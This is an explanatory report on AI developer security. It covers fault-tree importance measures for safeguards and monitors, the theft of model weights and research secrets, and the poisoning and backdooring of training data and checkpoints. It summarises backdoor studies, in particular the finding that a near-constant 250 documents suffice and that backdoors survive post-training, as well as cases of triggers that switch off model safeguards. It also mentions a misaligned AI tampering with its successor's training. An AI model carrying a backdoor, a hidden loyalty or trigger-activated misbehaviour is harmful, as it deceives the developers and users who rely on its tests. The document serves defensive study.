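In 1969, the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed a measure that separates a component's place in the system from its own probability of failing. The top event, at the root of a fault tree, is the failure of the whole system. A component's Birnbaum importance is the change in the probability of the top event per unit change in the component's probability of failing, with all other probabilities held fixed.

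Mathematically, this measure is a partial derivative, but Haugen and Rausand show in *Importance of Basic Events* that subtraction gives the same answer. The analyst calculates the chance of the top event if the component has failed, then subtracts the chance if it hasn't. Rausand explains in *Component Importance* that the result is also the chance that the rest of the system is in a state where this component decides whether the top event occurs.

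Suppose the top event happens if A fails, or if both B and C fail. The chances of failure are 0.05 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. These figures are purely illustrative, and the failures are independent. B and C both fail with a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance of the top event is:

0.05 + 0.1 − (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.145

| Component | Chance of failing | Top event if it has failed | Top event if it can't fail | Birnbaum importance | Reduction from making it perfect |
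|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.095 |

A is the least likely failure, but it matters most because it can cause the top event by itself. B makes a difference only when C has failed and A hasn't. B is more important than C because C fails more often, which leaves the system depending on B. Rausand shows that in any pair of independent components that back each other up, the more reliable one has the higher Birnbaum importance. If the system needs both components to work, the less reliable one has the higher importance.

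Birnbaum importance ignores a component's own chance of failing, which Haugen and Rausand note some may see as a weakness. This is an advantage for judging criticality, but it can mislead someone deciding where to spend money. They therefore also give a measure called improvement potential, which is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the component's own chance of failing. The last column of the table shows this measure, which reverses the order. Making A perfect would reduce the chance of the top event by only 0.045, because A rarely fails, while making either B or C perfect would reduce it by 0.095.

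Which measure to use depends on what the money can buy. If a fixed sum can reduce the chance of any one failure by 0.01, it is best spent on A, where it cuts the chance of the top event by 0.009. If the same sum can eliminate one failure, it is better spent on B or C. Since few safeguards are perfect, Rausand suggests a third calculation that uses the best reliability the component could realistically achieve.

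Birnbaum importance can also save research time. Rausand describes starting with rough estimates of each component's chance of failing, then looking for better data only on the components that turn out to be important.

### Single points of failure and common causes

In this example, A is a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure brings down the whole system because there is no backup or other way of working. The Department of Defense requires a separate list of all single points of failure, with each one's severity and the reasons for not removing it. The usual remedy is redundancy, which B and C already have because the system survives as long as one of them works.

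Redundancy is much less useful if a single event, which engineers call a common cause, can disable both components. Suppose whatever makes B fail always makes C fail too. B's chance of failing is still 0.2 and C's is still 0.5, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which raises the chance of the top event from 0.145 to 0.24. B is now effectively a single point of failure, although a diagram of the system would still show C as its backup.

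Rausand warns that the standard definition of Birnbaum importance doesn't work when components depend on each other in this way. Reliability researchers have since extended the measure to such cases, but the analyst still has to know that the dependence exists.

In Process E of the NIST method, the team looks for components that appear in several critical systems and for those that come from a single supplier. In the inventory example, it also looks for groups of components that are likely to wear out at about the same time. Teams that each analyse only one system could easily miss these links. For example, an AI developer with two monitors might find that both use the same underlying model and so probably miss the same kinds of misconduct.

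### Attackers who choose what fails

These calculations treat failures as accidents with fixed chances, but an attacker can respond to the defences. If the defender in the example makes A perfect and nothing else changes, the chance of the top event falls from 0.145 to 0.1. But if the attacker redirects effort from A to B and raises B's chance of failing to 0.28, the chance of the top event is 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. The defender has then reduced it by only 0.005, instead of the expected 0.045.

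An attacker can also cause failures that would rarely coincide by accident. B and C both fail by chance only one time in ten, but someone with access to both can disable them together. Against such an attacker, the individual chances matter less than which combinations of failures are enough to cause the top event. An attacker's change of plan can alter how likely A is to fail but not what depends on it, which is a good reason to judge consequences separately from likelihood.

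Neither the military standard nor the NIST method accounts for attackers who change targets. The Department of Defense has a separate procedure for hostile damage, in which analysts assume a given type and level of weapon and work out whether the system could still complete its mission. This avoids guessing the chance of an attack, but it doesn't show where the enemy would aim after seeing the defences. Paulsen and colleagues include security breaches among the events to consider and use threat assessments in the final review, but have no step for working out how attackers would react to the ranking. The attack–defence trees of Copae and colleagues come closer, because their attacker sees the defences before choosing a route.

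### Components whose failure hides other failures

Broken test systems, monitors and logs do harm when something else goes wrong and nobody notices, just as a broken smoke alarm does harm only when there is a fire. The model runs just as well when they are broken, so an analyst who looks at one failure at a time could easily conclude that they are unimportant.

Under Department of Defense procedures, engineers normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. If a failure would go unnoticed, they must also consider whether a second failure could be catastrophic or critical. When they analyse a safety device or a backup, they must assume that the problem it exists for has occurred, so they would judge a smoke alarm as if there were a fire. They also record what an operator would see, including false readings from a faulty instrument. In an AI evaluation, a grader that passes every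 answer would produce this kind of false reading.

Paulsen and colleagues reach a similar result in another way. In the inventory example, the engineers treat each safeguard as a separate system and rank it with the other systems. During the final review, the team considers what would happen if the safeguards failed, and raises the ratings of those that protect the newly important components. The business analyst also asks staff how they know that the information they rely on is correct. The method accounts for how long a failure lasts, which matters because an unnoticed failure can last a long time.

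Both methods therefore let analysts include such components, but neither solves a problem with the estimates. Suppose B is now a hidden flaw in a model and C is the failure of the test system to reveal it. C's importance is only 0.19, largely because the estimated chance of a flaw is 0.2. But a developer would probably base that estimate on the model's test results. If the test system has already failed without anyone noticing, the true chance of a flaw could be 0.6, and C's importance would then be 0.57.

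Better test results make the test system appear less important, even if the results look good only because the system is broken. The Department of Defense's rule for safety devices avoids this problem when engineers judge severity, because they assume that the flaw the device guards against exists. The problem returns when they multiply severity by an estimate of how likely the flaw is. A developer ranking its test systems should therefore assume the model is flawed, whatever the latest results show.

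## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Model weights and research secrets are among the most valuable things a thief could take from an AI developer. A company has to protect them differently because the weights are a very large file, while a research secret may be a single idea. The most detailed public work on both comes from RAND, which studied weights in 2024 and research secrets (which it calls "algorithmic insights") in 2026.

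### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND (2024) listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways an attacker can make progress towards stealing the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee or seizing a data centre by force. RAND included a vector if it could cite a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or, for a few state techniques, if several experts vouched that it had been used in secret.

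The experts rated feasibility for each grade of attacker from 1 to 5. A rating represents the rough likelihood that a single operation by the most capable attackers in that grade would succeed against an average technology company with level 1 defences. An operation counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

Each rating covers one operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, a state that ran 20 independent operations would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

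RAND treated any attack method rated above 1 as feasible when it assigned protective measures to security levels. Eight of the 38 methods are feasible for states but probably not for amateurs, professional criminals or insiders, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them.

RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. If a company has excellent network security but has forgotten about a backup copy of the weights, a thief can take the backup. An attack tree would show the network attack and the backup theft as branches of an OR node, because either one is enough to get the weights.

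### Secrets that leak through people

For the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through written worksheets, interviews and a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Most of the experts worked in security. Three specialised in human intelligence (getting information from people), but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Counting the entries in each category shows how the emphasis changed.

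| Category | Example | Weights (2024) | Research secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff into giving up a login | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access controls | Exploiting a flaw in the encryption | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access controls | Finding a less secure copy | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | Working out a model's weights from its answers | 5 | 5 |
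| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | Breaking into a building | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | Compromising a supplier | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 38 | 44 |

The first four categories, which cover conventional hacking, fall from 15 methods to 10. Eavesdropping, physical access and human intelligence together rise from 15 to 25. These totals depend partly on how finely the researchers divided each category, so they are only a rough guide.

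Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six of the methods as new and the other 38 as inherited, although those 38 don't exactly match the earlier list. For example, password cracking no longer has its own entry, while seduction now does. The six new methods are watching or listening from outside a building, planting a recording device inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, learning them from former staff, and poisoning data to make a model leak secrets.

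Some of these methods need very little skill. In a 2016 experiment cited by the study, testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to get sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment doesn't show how an AI company would do today, but researchers who work in shared offices or on trains face the same problem.

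The experts considered human intelligence (spying through people) the most serious kind of threat. They also judged several methods feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs: exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering (manipulating staff into helping) and attacks through software suppliers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes, and they require little sophistication from the attacker. A developer can therefore remove some of the easiest routes by closing old accounts and checking its settings before it spends anything on defences against spies.

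The ratings may already be partly out of date, because the workshop took place more than a year before the study appeared and AI agents have since become much better at finding flaws in software. That could make some of the technical methods available to less skilled attackers.

### How gap scores work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the experts' judgements to check whether each proposed security level was too weak or too strong. The experts answered yes or no on whether attackers could use each method and whether defences could counter it. The researchers combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the attackers' strength with the defence's to produce a gap score.

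In a hypothetical example, a crime syndicate's ability to use an attack method scores 4, and the level 3 defences against that method score 2. The attacker is ahead, so level 3 needs stronger measures. If the scores were reversed, level 3 might require companies to pay for more protection than they need. The researchers adjusted the levels on this basis, then asked the participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for corrections.

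Gap scores help find weak points, but scores built from yes-or-no answers partly measure how many experts agree. A method that all 20 experts consider barely feasible would score higher than one that half of them consider certain to work and the other half consider impossible.

A gap score also leaves out the harm a theft would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately didn't estimate the impact of losing particular secrets, and left companies to judge which are sensitive. A developer therefore also needs something like a criticality ranking, because a large gap for a minor secret may matter less than a small gap for the weights.

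### Why weights are easier to defend

The two assets differ in size, in where they are kept and in what a thief can do with them.

| | Model weights | Research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes for a frontier model | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Copies | A company can keep them on a limited number of servers | Laptops, documents, messages and people's memories |
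| Value to a thief | A working model, for anyone with the chips to run it | Better models for years, for anyone with the chips, data and staff to train them |
| Shelf life | Until better models are easy to get | From weeks to years |

Large files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte per second leave the server. Copying the model would take about 23 days, which would give the company a chance to notice. A 5-kilobyte description of a new training technique would get out in a fraction of a second.

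RAND includes hardware limits of this kind at level 4 for weights, though some of its experts thought they wouldn't work and would seriously interfere with legitimate use. Others thought they were extremely useful and could be added without much disruption.

Weights are also easier to defend than research secrets because few people need to see them. Engineers can use a model without seeing its weights, so a company can make staff go through an interface that answers requests but makes copying the weights hard. Researchers, however, have to know a training technique to use it, and they can then repeat it to a friend or take it to their next job.

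Some of the most valuable secrets can be easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It was one of the most important ideas in the field, yet the workshop participants thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other ideas become visible as soon as a company releases a product. Competitors could see that "reasoning" models worked and build their own without stealing anything.

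Whether weights or research secrets are worth more depends on the thief. Stolen weights are useful immediately, because the thief can run the model without doing any research. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A criminal group with no AI researchers would therefore probably prefer the weights.

A well-funded rival might prefer the secrets to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that stole 16 months' worth of progress could get the same performance with a quarter of the computing power. It could also use the stolen techniques in every later model.

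That advantage lasts only until someone finds a better technique or discovers the same one independently, which can take from weeks to years. RAND doesn't give a shelf life for weights. A stolen model loses commercial value as better models appear, but it keeps any dangerous abilities it had when it was stolen.

### Different levels for different assets

In RAND's example, a company that protects weights at level 4 and research secrets at level 2 would combine measures from two rows of the table below.

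| Level | Model weights | Research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-factor login and access logs | The same basics, with internal test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Access through interfaces that make copying hard, and two independent layers of security | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people |
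| 4 | Isolated storage, and four independent layers | Encryption between compartments, and separate security tests for each |
| 5 | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

The main defence for research secrets is compartmentalisation, which means dividing them so that no single person or system has them all. At level 4, even a spy who gets a job at the company should be able to reach only one compartment. This makes research harder, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts strongly agreed that compartments were necessary, but they disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Most experts from intelligence agencies considered these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

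Protecting secrets at level 4 and weights at level 2 would be harder to justify than the reverse. Someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection for weights as a precondition for protecting secrets.

A company that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets should still protect some secrets more strictly than others. At level 4, RAND recommends restricting sensitive details of how the company protects its weights. If everyone with level 2 access could see those details, a thief could use them to plan an attack on the weights.

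A company might reasonably choose level 2 for a technique it expects to publish soon, or that competitors can infer from its products. Level 2 is riskier for a secret that would stay valuable for years, because it isn't meant to stop insiders, and secrets leak mainly through people.

### What theft does to safety evidence

If a thief only copies a model's weights, the developer's evidence about its own copy still holds. But the developer has to establish that the thief didn't also change the weights, since anyone able to steal them may have been able to alter them.

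A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the thief can train it further. After that training, even the developer's test results on the model's own behaviour may not hold, because they came from different weights.

Theft of a model's weights can also weaken the evidence about how well the developer's own copy resists misuse. Developers often test how hard it is to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and many of these tests assume that attackers can only send it messages. A thief with the weights can study the model privately for as long as they like, and may find a way around the safeguards that also works on the developer's public version. The old tests would still be accurate, but the developer would face a stronger attacker than it tested for.

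Stolen research secrets affect assurance less directly, because they don't alter any model or test result. But they help rivals catch up, and a developer that is losing its lead may feel pressure to spend less time on testing. This is plausible, though RAND's studies don't measure it.

The spread of a technique can also do some good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider what would have happened if someone had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, before its inventors published it. The thief could have made every later model more useful and better aligned. The researchers regard it as an open question whether society benefits when general improvements in AI spread. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a technique makes it easier to build something dangerous.

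### Protection in practice

There is little public evidence of how well developers protect model weights or research secrets, beyond the fact that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed weight thefts. By 2024, RAND had counted one leak, or arguably two, involving a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most of the advanced attackers it considered, such as state hacking groups, stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

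RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 security for model weights, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably either already have the first two levels of measures for protecting research secrets or should want them.

In the first of two cases from October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. Its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws.

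凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news summary of *Washington Post* reporting, gives a fuller account. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and staff messages about advanced AI models. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced companies.

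Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but said they hadn't reached any model weights, AI system code or customer conversations. It also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party tools, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

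The two companies still disagree about what the intrusion means. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although many companies struggle with this.

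Both accounts fit RAND's view that weights are easier to protect than secrets. Cathedral didn't get the weights but got into staff messages about advanced models, one place where research secrets accumulate. It is unclear whether those messages contained any.

In the second case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations. OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September, roughly two days after someone put it there. Prosecutors say that security footage showed the engineer near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it, and that staff later found a similar device in his bag.

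Officials believe a listening device found in an OpenAI conference room was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Research secrets could still have been lost, since a recorder can capture a conversation without access to any computer that holds the model. The device's contents were encrypted, which may make it hard for OpenAI to find out what it recorded.

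Planting a device inside a building is one of the six methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to RAND's list in July. Their best-known example is a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device that US intelligence didn't find until 1952.

The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to 凤凰网, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. On 24 November, a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

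## Tampering with training data and checkpoints

Unlike theft, tampering leaves a developer with a model that an attacker has partly shaped, and the developer may unknowingly keep testing, selling and building on it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne describe what an attacker could make a model do, who might try, and how they would probably do it. They wrote it partly because there was no equivalent for tampering of RAND's work on theft, so their threat model has no accompanying expert ratings or security levels.

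### What an attacker could make a model do

Sabotage can make a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to reveal most of it, but Banerjee is a little less confident in a companion post. Some attacks could make the model worse at real work without lowering its test scores, and a developer that saw the scores fall might struggle to find out why. The post's examples from outside AI include Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

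Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion, in which the model serves the attacker. The least worrying is systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by questioning the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. Removing it is harder because developers can rarely trace a bias to particular training examples.

An attacker who plants a basic backdoor has to choose between reach and concealment. Banerjee thinks a coding model that wrote insecure code for every American customer would probably be caught in testing before release. Testers would be unlikely to find a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase, but it would affect only the few projects that contained the phrase.

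The most serious form is a secret loyalty, where the model would work for the attacker in any situation, using its own judgement and needing no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities this requires but may soon have them. According to Banerjee, the danger depends on the assumptions that training can reliably give a model a particular disposition and that other people would find it hard to prove the disposition is there. Banerjee considers both plausible but is fairly unsure.

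### Who might try it

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. States have the money and the motive, and some have sabotaged weapons programmes and industrial plants. Their main constraint is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught.

Insiders come next and are moderately likely to try tampering. Junior researchers handle training data and weights every day, often with little scrutiny. Executives can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but they are less likely to succeed and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth attacker is a misaligned AI system, which might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals.

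Criminal gangs are missing from the list because theft and ransomware pay better than tampering. They are one of the main groups to plan for in weight theft, so a developer that bases protection of its training data on who would want to steal its model could prepare for the wrong attackers. The likelihoods are two researchers' judgement, given without numbers.

### Poisoned data, edited weights and swapped models

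An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its training data or its weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the greater threat. Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, so an outsider can try to poison it without breaking into anything. But the outsider can't control whether the material survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect.

Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Insiders also have a better chance of success because they can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully, too, because they associate poisoning with the internet.

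In their view, direct changes to the weights leave traces. If an attacker sets some of the weights to zero, the zeros are easy to see, and if the attacker adds random noise, the model's prediction error jumps. Developers routinely save checkpoints during training and record the error at each one, so the jump would stand out. Banerjee adds that developers who have the information to detect an attack may still skip these checks if they are in a hurry.

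The exception is a swapped checkpoint, where an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. The swap leaves no visible damage, and the developer's precautions with its data don't protect against it.

This exception is a large one because the argument about traces mostly covers sabotage, since zeroed weights and random noise are ways of breaking a model. Someone who wanted to subvert a model through its weights would have little reason to use either, and would more likely retrain a copy and swap it for the original. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes swapping as potentially much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack.

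### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

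The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

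The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means the writing has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

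Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's, but the extra clean text did not weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

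The experiment has clear limits. Gibberish is an easily noticed and fairly harmless behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a particular document into a developer's training set, rather than writing enough documents.

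### What later experiments add

Two of these gaps have since narrowed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, a harmful action set off by a trigger, survived the post-training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind of trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

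The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger and did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. A safety case that relied on those tests would look equally convincing for a poisoned model and a clean one.

Most of these results came from far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained about 420,000. But the largest model Hu and colleagues tested still occasionally took the harmful action when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. So a small, fixed amount of poisoned data may be enough to produce a harmful behaviour too, though much less reliably.

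The number needed is not always 250, however. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments with a different backdoor. They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for optimism. The researchers planted text that favoured one company over a rival and measured how often models preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised this figure from 52.5% to 71.5% before post-training. After clean post-training, the figure was 54.0% with the poison and 51.3% without it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

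Post-training therefore protected larger models better in one study and worse in the other. This may be because ordinary post-training can remove a general preference but doesn't affect a response to a trigger that never appears during that training. Neither study tested this explanation, and all the models in both were much smaller than frontier models.

Sabotage seems to follow a different rule from backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data grows. They found approximately:

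Δ = C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Because the damage depends on the share, an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse has to add more poisoned data as the training set grows. A larger training set therefore gives some protection against this kind of sabotage, though it may not protect against a backdoor.

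There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it to drop its safeguards on cue. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote. Banerjee's post describes an accident, in which xAI's Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny's posts that Pliny's name was enough to switch off its safeguards.

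Banerjee also looked into the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. Chatbots sometimes cite these sites when they search the web, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through its training.

### How accurate a filter has to be

The obvious defence is to filter out poisoned text before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate the filter would need to be for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in total. They assume that the 250-document result holds and that each document has 1,150 tokens, which gives about 287,000 poisoned tokens.

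Suppose the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. One token in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many:

287,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

287 million ÷ 100 trillion = 0.00029% of the training data

| Poison the filter catches | Poisoned tokens needed | Documents needed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287,000 | 250 | 0.00000029% |
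| 99% | 28.7 million | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 250,000 | 0.00029% |

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model about 385 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, and nobody has shown that. The token count is also too low, though correcting it hardly affects the argument. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, or 420,000 for all 250, which raises the final figures to 420 million and 0.00042%.

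A more serious problem is that the percentage makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. If an attack's success depends on the number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found, then the filter has raised the number the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000.

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that text an attacker tries to add to a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set after ordinary crawling and clean-up. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts, and 250,000 documents would take about 190 million. These are rough figures from simulations of one public data pipeline, and an attacker who chose pages well would need fewer attempts. An insider who can add data directly avoids this problem.

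The calculation also assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting past the filter. But poisoned documents for one backdoor may resemble each other, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Banerjee and Aarne cite published work in which poisoned data got past a filter even though its operators had specified exactly what it should detect. A filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will catch poison like that.

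Filters also throw away good text. If one wrongly rejected 1% of the imaginary training set, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Many methods that work well in small experiments are impractical for this reason.

### Where the other defences fail

Developers can also keep provenance records, which list where each document came from, when the developer collected it, how it has changed since and, for synthetic text, which model wrote it. These records are most useful after a poisoning, when the developer needs to find the source of the poisoned data and everything else that came from that source. They can't show that a document is harmless, because a poisoned web page can have a complete and accurate record.

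Records of the training data could also make a thorough check possible. Banerjee suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It would also miss a trigger that wasn't recorded, so the records have to be complete.

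Write-once storage protects data from later tampering because nobody can alter a file after saving it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it, along with keeping copies in several places and regularly comparing their digital fingerprints. Google lists access control, integrity checks and an inventory of data and models among its controls against poisoning, and warns that an insider could alter datasets in storage or during training. But write-once storage doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when the company saved it.

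A signed checkpoint carries a cryptographic signature showing who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. A developer can detect a swapped model by checking the models on its servers against signed checkpoints. This works badly during training, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. In principle, an auditor could repeat the training run and see whether it produces the same model, but training normally involves some randomness, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on making runs repeatable. Saving everything needed to reconstruct each step would take an enormous amount of storage. Signatures also don't detect poisoned training data, since a model trained on it can still have a valid signature.

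Requiring several people to approve changes makes it harder for one insider to act alone. Banerjee and Aarne would apply this rule to datasets, filters and the release of new models. It fails if the approvers collude or if an executive can overrule them. It can also fail when everyone is honest, because approvers of a dataset of a billion documents have to rely on someone else's summary of it.

Inspecting the finished model is the last chance to catch tampering. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on about 800 models built with backdoors, with up to 70 billion parameters. It assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to fear, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison. No method reliably found every backdoor.

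Methods that search automatically for a suspicious input found general ways of getting round the model's safeguards but never recovered the planted trigger. A much simpler method, trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time, identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, whereas a defender wouldn't know it and couldn't list every possible phrase or topic. Hughes and colleagues did find that safeguards that are unusually easy to get round are a useful warning sign that a model may have been poisoned.

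Forethought's note sorts measures against tampering into three levels. At the lowest level, a company only inspects its finished models. At the middle level, it also prevents anyone from swapping them, and at the highest, it also keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. The note's author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at the lowest level, and expects that even the middle level won't be enough in the long run.

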